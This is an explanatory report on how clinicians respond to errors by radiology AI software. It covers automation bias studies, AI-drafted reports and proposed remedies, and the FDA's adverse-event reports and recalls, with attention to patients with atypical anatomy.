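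People who write case reports also have different motives. Cacciapuoti and Cardoso both work in hospitals, and each described a false alarm that doctors had corrected. Such a case reflects well on the staff, but a hospital that missed a cancer while using its software might worry that publishing the case would lead to a lawsuit. A company has a commercial reason to publish a case in which its product would have found a cancer, as Imagen did. RT Medical points out that routine successes are rarely published.

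Reports of software errors in people with reversed organs are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that the errors are rare, because few people have the condition and a lung nodule detector would not mark the heart, so a doctor would have no marking there to dispute.

Researchers can find unnoticed misses by having experts reread every scan, or a random sample. In the 2025 study of head injuries, this revealed one haemorrhage that the original report had missed but the software had found. The software missed 11 others, all of which were in the original reports. One was a small bleed in the ventricles of an 83-year-old patient who had fallen. The patient spent four days under observation and went home without needing treatment. No haemorrhage in that study was missed by both the software and the original report, whereas both missed the nine lung clots in the Swedish study of abdominal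 scans. One likely reason is that doctors who scan an injured head are already looking for bleeding.

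## How clinicians respond when the AI is wrong

Hospitals rely on radiologists to catch the software's errors. The study of head injuries and the Swedish study of lung clots suggest that radiologists do this better for some findings than for others, but neither shows whether the software's output makes them more or less careful.

A reader study can test how clinicians respond to wrong AI output. Clinicians read scans whose diagnoses the researchers already know, sometimes with the software's output and sometimes without it. Often each clinician reads every scan twice, several weeks apart, so that they are less likely to remember it. The researchers can choose scans the software got wrong, or alter its output to create errors. If clinicians do worse with wrong output than with none, that is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

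### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

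| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every mammogram the radiologists read came with a suggestion, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

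Real products are wrong less often than 12 times in 40. According to Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, Aidoc's software agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans for lung clots at Northwell Health. They disagreed on about 715 scans across the health system in 18 months. Radiologists who rarely see an error may become less watchful than those in an experiment where errors are frequent.

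In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used a real model and a much larger group. They analysed estimates by 140 radiologists of the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays from 324 patients. A radiologist's error was the distance between that estimate and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI ranged from reducing one radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing another's by 1.3.

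Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI, and weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more than stronger ones. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. A radiologist who does badly on a case by chance will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI, so using the same cases for both measurements would have made weaker radiologists seem to gain more.

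Radiologists did worse on the 15 findings combined, and on half of them individually, when the AI's predictions were inaccurate. The two studies disagree less about experience than they seem to, because Dratsch and colleagues measured resistance to wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all advice. A radiologist who resists wrong suggestions may also reject some right ones.

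### Accepting a false alarm

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how radiologists react to false alarms, many of which are caused by harmless anatomy. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial detector, mdbrain. On half the scans, the detector had marked a harmless feature, such as a looping vessel or the funnel-shaped origin of a small branch.

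Without the detector, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the marked place in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in only 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so a false alarm can still lead to another scan.

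Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, examined mammograms that a radiologist or a commercial AI product had already read. Four radiologists then gave a second reading and could change the result. Across human and AI first readings, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). Among the product's false alarms, they corrected 63% of those caused by large benign calcifications but only 21% of those caused by benign masses. Large calcifications usually look harmless, whereas a benign mass can closely resemble cancer.

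The study excluded women with implants or previous breast surgery, so its correction rates may not apply to scars and clips, which cause many false alarms in ordinary screening.

### Ending the search because the software found nothing

A false alarm gives the radiologist a specific place to check. When the software misses something, the radiologist has to find it without help and may search less thoroughly because nothing is marked. Some writers, including in Knowable Magazine, call this less thorough search automation complacency.

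For rare diseases and common diseases with an unusual appearance, overlooking a finding the AI missed is probably more dangerous than accepting a false alarm. A detector often leaves these diseases unmarked, and the patient may then go home without a diagnosis, whereas a false alarm usually leads to another test. False alarms are the main concern for surgical changes and harmless findings that look like disease.

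Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied both errors in *Automation bias in action*. Ten British breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with Lunit's product. Cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the product had misread.

| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
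|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on 14 cases in which the software missed the cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on 14 cases in which it raised a false alarm | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader therefore found about ten of the 14 cancers the software missed when working without it, but only five or six when using it. Surprisingly, the software's false alarms seemed to make readers more accurate. The product attaches a score to each mark, and low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three AI marks, scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

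Another possible explanation is that readers became less willing overall to call women back in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as in the table. Every reader used the software in the second round, so the design cannot separate its effect from that of repeating the test. The eye tracking gives some evidence that readers searched less thoroughly with AI. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a difference of only 6%.

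An earlier Swedish experiment with the same product found a similar shift. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. When the radiologists had the software's output, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously found.

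The paper's counts show that radiologists wrongly withdrew a suspicion in about 5% of readings with architectural distortion and about 6% of those with calcifications. This contradicts the paper's claim that wrong withdrawals were more common for subtle signs, such as distortion, than for calcifications. After seeing the AI's output, radiologists withdrew their suspicion in 46 of 202 readings with distortion and 17 of 215 with calcifications, but 36 of the 46 withdrawals were correct, compared with 5 of the 17.

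Clinicians also seem to read scans differently in routine work when the software marks nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) cites a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which software shortened the average reading from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when it found nothing, and made no difference when it found something. Faster reading is the intended benefit for normal scans, but patients whose disease the software cannot detect get the shorter reading too. Kim and colleagues found that many of their readers worried little about missed aneurysms because they assumed a commercial product would have high sensitivity.

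Radiologists can also miss unexpected findings when they read scans without AI. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. *Diagnostic Imaging* (2025) quotes Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, as saying that readers are more likely to miss a disease when it is rare.

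### When readers overrule the software

Radiologists do reject wrong AI output, as the pacemaker patient's doctors did. Sossavi and colleagues compared equally wrong first readings and found that the odds of correction were about twice as high for AI readings as for radiologists' readings. Most of this difference came from false alarms. More frequent correction did not make up for the AI product's lower specificity, and final accuracy was 80.8% after an AI first reading and 85.0% after a human one.

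In other studies, radiologists did better with AI than alone. Kim and colleagues' readers found 97% of aneurysms with the detector and 88% without it, with no change in overall specificity. RSNA reports that 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms were more accurate with AI support. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

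The most relevant result for anatomical variants comes from fetal ultrasound. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) tested Sonio Suspect, which looks for eight abnormal findings, including mirrored organs in the chest and in the abdomen. Thirteen American physicians read 750 still images with and without the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from 54% to 89% and their specificity from 81% to 88%. Sensitivity improved for all eight findings, and agreement between readers rose most for the mirrored organs. Some of the researchers work for the product's maker.

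The physicians still accepted most of the software's errors, following it in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding and about 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. False alarms about mirrored organs, however, were among those they corrected most often. This does not prove automation bias, because the same physicians missed nearly half of all the findings without the software. The study shows that software can help people recognise a variant that its developers put on the list, but it does not show what happens with a variant they left out.

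An improvement on average is compatible with harm to atypical patients. Let s be the software's sensitivity for a certain form of a disease, a the share of marked cases that the reader finds, and b the share of unmarked cases that the reader finds. The pair's sensitivity is then

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose that readers working alone find 85% of the cancers the software would mark and 71% of those it would miss. With the software's output, these figures change to 95% and 39%. The 71% and 39% come from Taib and colleagues, and the other two are assumptions. If 5% of cancers are atypical, the results are:

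| | Software's sensitivity | Reader alone | Reader with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cancers | 95% | 84% | 92% |
| Atypical cancers | 40% | 77% | 61% |
| All cancers | 92% | 84% | 91% |

A study that reported only the last row would correctly show that the software helps. With these numbers, the software helps on any form of the disease that it detects with more than 76% sensitivity, and does harm below that. None of the mammography studies above reports separate results for atypical cancers, so the size of any such harm is unknown.

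### Reports drafted by AI

A drafted report can lead to both errors, because it may name a disease the patient does not have or describe an atypical organ as normal. A written statement that an organ is normal may well reassure clinicians more than the absence of a mark on the scan.

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists edited simulated AI drafts, half of which contained one to three deliberate errors. They worked faster than with a standard template (435 seconds per report instead of 573), and the number of clinically significant errors in their final reports did not change significantly. With only three readers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

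Results from clinical use are also reassuring on average. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied 11,980 X-ray readings in which radiologists used AI drafts. Reporting was 15.5% more efficient, and other radiologists rated the reports no less accurate. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts scored slightly higher on report quality than colleagues who wrote their own reports (4.36 compared with 4.12).

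The largest set of results came from a vendor, Aidoc, which released a study of its investigational AI report drafter on 30 November 2026. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes it as a preliminary study covering more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Independent specialists reviewed the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts.

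| Reports with a clinically significant discrepancy | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |

These are relative reductions of 45% and 31%. Blinding the reviewers was a sound precaution, but the comparison also depends on whether the two groups of reports came from similar patients and equally skilled radiologists. A reviewer who overlooks the same unusual finding as the original radiologist will count the report as correct.

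Imaging Technology News gives discrepancy rates for all CT scans and chest X-rays, but no separate rate for atypical cases. In 10,000 CT reports, those rates mean 440 discrepancies without AI drafts and 240 with them. The total could still fall from 440 to 240 even if 100 of the reports were for atypical cases and drafts tripled the discrepancies in them from 10 to 30.

Radiologists' own impressions cannot show whether they missed a finding. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), AI drafts cut the average time for a CT report from 26 to 13 minutes. The radiologists said they had missed nothing in their own review, but a person cannot report a finding they never noticed. The paper calls for separate tests of accuracy and safety.

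### Which remedies reduce errors

The simplest proposal is for radiologists to form an opinion before they see the AI's output. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends this to trainees as the easiest protection available, but his own experiment gives it little support. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms after his team had shifted 30% of the AI's suggested grades by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw it first, and changed their opinion to match it in 61 of 180 (34%) when they had already given their own.

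Pesapane and colleagues also suggest that radiologists write down their first opinion, which might make them slower to abandon it. They did not test whether this reduces errors.

Heat maps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the software, had a larger effect in the same experiment. With them, the two rates fell to 18% and 17%. The odds of following a wrong suggestion that came first were 62% lower in the raw figures and 44% lower after statistical adjustment.

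The heat-map session came last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. The team also created the errors artificially, by altering the grades but keeping the model's own heat maps, so a map could conflict with the altered grade and alert the radiologist. When a model is wrong in clinical use, its heat map may highlight the misleading feature that caused the error. If the model has not learned to recognise a disease, the map may highlight nothing useful.

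AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Better-written explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct diagnosis, but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). One patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, with a persuasive description of the scan, and four of five readers accepted it. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

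Another common proposal is to display the software's confidence. Dratsch recommended this in 2023, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, as does Nina Kottler, a radiology AI executive, in Knowable Magazine. Song and colleagues found that readers made better use of suggestions when the model was more confident, possibly in part because models tend to be more confident about easy cases. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, Lunit's product already displayed scores, yet readers still missed many more cancers when the software missed them too. Scores attached to marks can't help readers with a cancer the software hasn't marked.

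Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors set thresholds to reduce misses, because radiologists may dismiss the extra false alarms. That might suit experienced readers, but the novices in Kim and colleagues' study did not dismiss false alarms. More marks also slow reading. In Taib and colleagues' study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for a mammogram without marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

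Sossavi and colleagues randomly varied whether second readers knew that the first reading came from AI or from a person. The correction rate was 19.1% when they knew, compared with 13.6% when they did not. The gain is modest, but identifying the source takes almost no effort. Most hospital AI software is already identified as AI, so the finding matters mainly where AI results appear alongside human ones in the same format.

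Training on known failures has the least evidence. Sossavi and colleagues gave all their second readers a one-page summary of the product's common errors, so the study could not measure the summary's effect. Kottler argues that radiologists need specific warnings, for instance that a product is often wrong when the patient has moved in the scanner. Similar warnings could cover surgical clips or diseases missing from the product's list. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of physicians had received no training about AI, and only 11% had received a lot.

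## Adverse event reports and recalls at the FDA

The main public record of device failures in the United States is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's database of reports about deaths, injuries and malfunctions linked to medical devices. The law requires some of these reports, whereas publishing a case report is voluntary. MAUDE in principle covers every authorised product, but it contains very few reports about software that reads scans.

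### Who must report, and what

The duties depend on who learns of the problem, as FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explains.

| | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, on the same condition | 30 calendar days |
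| Hospital or imaging centre | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | No duty to report | 10 working days |

Manufacturers must report a problem to the FDA within five working days if it needs urgent action to protect the public. A hospital that finds its software has missed a cancer does not have to report it unless the patient died or suffered a serious injury. Doctors and patients can also send the FDA voluntary reports.

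The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines its terms broadly. A malfunction is any failure to meet the product's specifications, which include every claim on the label, or to perform as intended. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A device has "caused or contributed" to an injury if it may have been a factor, including through poor design, poor labelling or a user's mistake.

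However, nobody has to file a report if a qualified person, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the harm. The same applies to a malfunction if that person could reasonably conclude that a repeat would be unlikely to cause serious harm.

An adverse event report describes the patient, the event, the device and the person who first reported the problem. The manufacturer adds codes for how it investigated and what it concluded. According to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), the manufacturer must include whatever it can learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device. Each event is also classified as a death, an injury or a malfunction. If the patient had unusual anatomy or a rare disease, a researcher would probably have to find that in the written description.

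### How a missed cancer can leave no report

Suppose a woman has breast cancer beneath the nipple, where Lunit's product missed several tumours in Woo's study. The software does not mark the cancer, the radiologist reads the mammogram as normal, and the woman finds a lump fourteen months later.

Before anyone can file an adverse event report, as with a published case, someone has to look at the old mammogram together with the software's output. If the patient has changed hospitals, her new doctors may have neither. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists other reasons why device problems go unreported: staff do not connect the harm with a device, do not know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is rare.

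Someone then has to decide that the software contributed. The radiologist missed the cancer too, and might have missed it without the software. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the typical reader missed 29% of the cancers the software had missed when reading without it, and 61% when reading with it. If those rates applied here, and the software never helped readers find such cancers, it would be responsible for about half of the misses (32 of every 61). But nobody could tell whether this woman's was one of them. The law requires only that the device may have been a factor, yet a doctor could also reasonably conclude that the radiologist was to blame.

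The software may also have worked as designed. If the label gives a sensitivity of 90%, the manufacturer expects the product to miss one cancer in ten. A single miss is consistent with that claim, even if sensitivity for tumours beneath the nipple is only 40%. The manufacturer's argument is stronger when the product isn't meant to detect the disease, such as Paget's disease on an X-ray analysed by a fracture detector. The case may still be reportable, because a serious injury can be reportable without any malfunction, but the manufacturer has a reason to regard it as an ordinary limitation.

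If a radiologist finds a cancer that the software missed, the patient is not harmed and the hospital does not have to report the error. The FDA's adverse event reports can therefore leave out the errors that show why the software needs oversight.

Some missed diagnoses reach MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports for medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had a HeartFlow analysis in January 2019, which uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. The result was negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and after another CT scan revealed the error, doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. The company reported an injury and, after investigating, blamed an analyst's mistake rather than the software.

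Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label because the device had not caused the harm. The FDA's definition includes user error, so the label is defensible, but a researcher who counted injuries without reading the description could wrongly blame the algorithm.

Babic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to 2021. It includes a closer parallel to a scan showing a disease that the product was not designed to detect. Five people had heart attacks while a consumer heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The device was designed to detect irregular rhythms, not heart attacks, and its manufacturer attributed the events to use error. One of the five had delayed seeking help because of the result.

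In both examples, a medical emergency soon contradicted the reassuring result. A slow-growing cancer produces no such early sign of an error, and the patient may never learn that software analysed her scan.

### What the reports are about

Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023, and found 943 reports linked to them. The FDA gives each type of device a three-letter product code. The 943 reports fall under 20 codes, of which these are the most relevant here:

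| Type of device (code) | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification of microbes (PEX) | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| Blood glucose monitoring (NBW) | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| Simulation of blood flow in the heart's arteries (PJA) | 94 | 7 | 0 | 101 |
| Blood cell counting (GKZ) | 80 | 1 | 0 | 81 |
| Radiotherapy planning (MUJ) | 43 | 5 | 0 | 48 |
| MRI scanners (LNH) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 19 |
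| CT scanners (JAK) | 15 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| General radiology image processing (LLZ) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Radiology triage software (QAS) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The other 11 codes | 63 | 8 | 0 | 71 |

Triage software has two reports in total. The FDA authorised the first product of this type only in 2018, which shortens the period in which reports could have been made, but two is still very few for software that analyses scans for strokes and lung clots. The table has no row for QDQ, the code for software that detects and helps diagnose lesions suspicious for cancer, or for QBS, the code for fracture detectors.

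By Lunde's count, radiology makes up 78% of AI devices, but its products (scanners, image processing, triage and radiotherapy planning) account for only about 12% of the adverse event reports.

Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure does not fit their own table. Four devices can belong to at most four codes, and the four largest codes contain 776 reports, or 82%. It takes 12 codes to reach 98%. Even so, most of the reports concern two products, a Biomerieux system for identifying microbes and DarioHealth's glucose monitor. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, so the high counts do not show that these products are unusually dangerous.

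Many of the reports lack basic information:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% figure may be too high, because the counts in the paper (610 of 943 reports) give 65%. Missing dates and places are a particular problem for imaging software because its accuracy can change with a new version or a different scanner. Without the date and place of an error, an investigator may be unable to tell which software version or type of scanner was involved.

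The event types can also mislead. Both deaths in the table were of people who used the Dario glucose monitor. In one case the family made clear that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved.

A report about an AI device may not involve its AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 such reports in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024). They judged 108 (25%) potentially related to AI and found too little information to decide about another 148 (34%).

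In the analysis of 266 reports, one model of mammography machine accounted for 184, mostly because of mechanical faults such as parts that moved unexpectedly or scans that stopped halfway. Problems in acquiring data contributed to 82% of the events, and algorithm errors contributed to 25 events (9%). Only one report involved a CADe product, the type that marks findings on a scan. The most common harm was an extra dose of X-rays when staff had to repeat a scan.

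Mistakes in using a device contributed to only 18 of those 266 events, but 10 of the 18 harmed a patient. The other 248 involved faults in the device itself, and 33 of them harmed a patient. The higher share of harm among use mistakes may partly reflect the reporting rules, since a manufacturer does not have to report a user's mistake that caused no death or serious injury.

### What an unconfirmed report can establish

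The best-known account of these reports, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), focuses on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi does not read scans for disease. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plans a path between two points.

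The device drew eight reports in its roughly three years on the market before that change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. In about four years afterwards, there were at least 100 reports, and at least 10 people were injured. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that there is no credible evidence of a causal connection.

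Reports rose from about 2.7 a year to 25, roughly ninefold. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would not have changed. Doctors may also have become more inclined to report problems. MAUDE does not record how often a device is used, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish these explanations from a real loss of safety. The timing is a good reason to investigate but does not establish the cause.

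Another report in the Reuters investigation alleges that Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound images, mislabels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts. The report does not mention harm to any patient, and the product's owner, Samsung Medison, said that it does not indicate a safety issue. An investigator would need the images to evaluate the claim. Mislabelling would suggest a general fault if it occurred on ordinary fetuses, but if it occurred only on those with unusual anatomy, it would suggest the kind of error that Mayer and colleagues found in vision-language models.

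The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed an event in only one case. If the company is right, there were far fewer missed events than reports. But it was assessing its own product, and it declined to explain every incident in full.

Reuters counted 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 (8%) mention software, algorithms or programming. Handley and colleagues considered a larger share, 25%, potentially related to AI, but the two figures measure different things. A word search will miss a report that describes a wrong result without mentioning software, and will include one about a program that merely failed to start.

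The FDA warns that adverse event reports may be incomplete, that several can describe the same incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. In *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, the agency describes them as only one of several sources of information about products on the market.

### Recalls

A recall is a manufacturer's action to correct or remove a product that breaks the FDA's rules, often because it could harm patients. For software, it may mean an update while hospitals continue to use the product. Recalls are better evidence of a fault than adverse event reports, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. Three studies have counted them for AI devices, with different results:

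| | Devices studied | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers devices cleared by July 2023 and recalls found in a November 2024 search, so every device had been on the market for at least 15 months. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers devices authorised up to August 2024 and recalls up to the same month, so the newest devices had almost no time to be recalled.

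Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one recall covering three products counted as three. A device could also have several recalls, and the 60 devices averaged three each. The total of 182 recalls therefore does not mean that manufacturers had found 182 separate faults. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that a spokesperson for the US health department was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

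Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route. These figures are shares of recalls, not of devices, although Reuters describes the difference as twice the recall rate. The comparison also partly reflects the age of the products, since a device cleared in 2023 could not have had a fifth-year recall by late 2024. An estimate that allows for this still shows that recalls are more common in the first year than in later years, with about 3.4% of devices recalled in their first year and another 4.8% over the next four.

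Few of the recalls seem to concern diagnostic accuracy on particular kinds of patient. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 to diagnostic or measurement errors, but that count includes AI devices that do not read scans. Lin and colleagues give an example for each recalled device, and only one describes software whose low sensitivity could delay diagnosis. Other examples include a program that could bring up another patient's scan for comparison and two products that could flip images.

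A flipped image would make an ordinary patient appear to have situs inversus, and would make the organs of someone with the condition look normal. Neither result would be an error in recognising anatomy.

Ren and colleagues tried to identify which features of a device predict a recall. They modelled the chance that a manufacturer recalls a device by time t as

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^α × e^η),

where λ and α describe how the risk develops over time and η adds up the effects of the device's features. Each feature multiplies the hazard, the rate of recall among devices not yet recalled, by a fixed number called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means twice the rate. The 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true ratio with 95% probability, if the model is right.

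| Feature | Recalled devices with the feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 29 of 239 | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| A reported problem with how people used the device | 12 of 31 | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| A report with insufficient information | 9 of 18 | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| Radiology device | 30 of 692 | 1.52 | 0.84 to 5.20 |
| No information on whether a clinical study took place | 13 of 180 | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

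Only the first of these intervals excludes 1, the value for no effect. Ren and colleagues treated a feature as raising the risk if its ratio had at least an 80% probability of being above 1, which allows up to a one in five chance that the effect is absent or goes the other way. The radiology result is especially doubtful because manufacturers had recalled 4.3% of radiology devices, compared with 6.2% of all other devices.

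The first result is mildly reassuring about programs that only read scans. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of 664 standalone software products (2.1%), compared with 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware. Hardware has more parts that can fail, and a failure such as a cracked handle is easier to notice than low sensitivity for an unusual tumour.

A link between clinical evidence and fewer recalls is plausible but uncertain. Recall rates were 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% for those without one, but the difference was much smaller after adjustment. For a typical radiology device that combined software with hardware and had no safety reports, the estimated one-year chance of recall was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without. Lee and colleagues found a stronger association, with odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices that had no reported validation (95%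 confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues used a model designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

A company can also improve its software without a recall. The rules published by eCFR do not require manufacturers to report a change that improves performance if it neither reduces a risk to health nor remedies a violation of the law. Lee and colleagues did not count updates unless companies had labelled them as recalls. A developer that retrained a chest X-ray model to recognise mirrored hearts might well regard this as an ordinary improvement, and no recall would then record the earlier weakness.

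### Proposals to change the reports

Babic and colleagues argue that some failures of AI cannot be identified from one patient. If software gives a patient an 80% probability of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives that probability to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated. A system that collects reports on single patients will not detect this miscalibration.

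They therefore propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have substantially retrained a model or hospitals have begun using it under different conditions. They also want better checks on missing information, separate results for different patient groups, and a record of whether the error came from the software or the person using it. Ideally, an independent investigator would establish whether the device was involved before a company files a report of a death or serious injury.

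Of these, results by group would be the most useful for atypical patients, because a manufacturer can pool cases from many hospitals. For example, DeepHealth's European customers probably examine about 70 people with situs inversus (mirrored organs) every three months. Someone would still have to record which patients have the condition. Babic and colleagues mention demographic and socioeconomic groups, but characteristics such as age and income don't identify these patients.

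Another of their proposals is less suited to atypical scans. They want manufacturers to test stability, meaning that similar patients should get similar results. In mathematical terms, for any two patients x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K × d(x, x′),

where f is the software's output, d measures how different the patients are, and K is a fixed limit. This would detect a skin cancer program that gives different answers for two similar moles because one patient has paler skin. But a model that reports two separate kidneys for everyone satisfies the condition perfectly, with K equal to zero. Its fault is that it gives the same answer to patients whose anatomy differs.

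Adding fields for unusual anatomy, previous surgery and the final diagnosis would be a more direct change. Researchers could then find relevant reports without reading every description. The new fields would not help with errors that nobody notices or reports.

### From few reports to few harms

None of these analyses of reports and recalls has a category for atypical cases, so they do not estimate how often these patients are harmed. Given other evidence, the small number of reports is only weak support for the conclusion that harm is rare.

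At Northwell Health alone, Aidoc's software and the radiologists disagreed over lung clots about 715 times in 18 months. Some of these were the radiologists' errors, and most of the software's errors probably did no harm. Even so, Babic and colleagues found only two reports in MAUDE for all triage software in the country up to the end of 2023, so the number of reports there is clearly not a count of errors.

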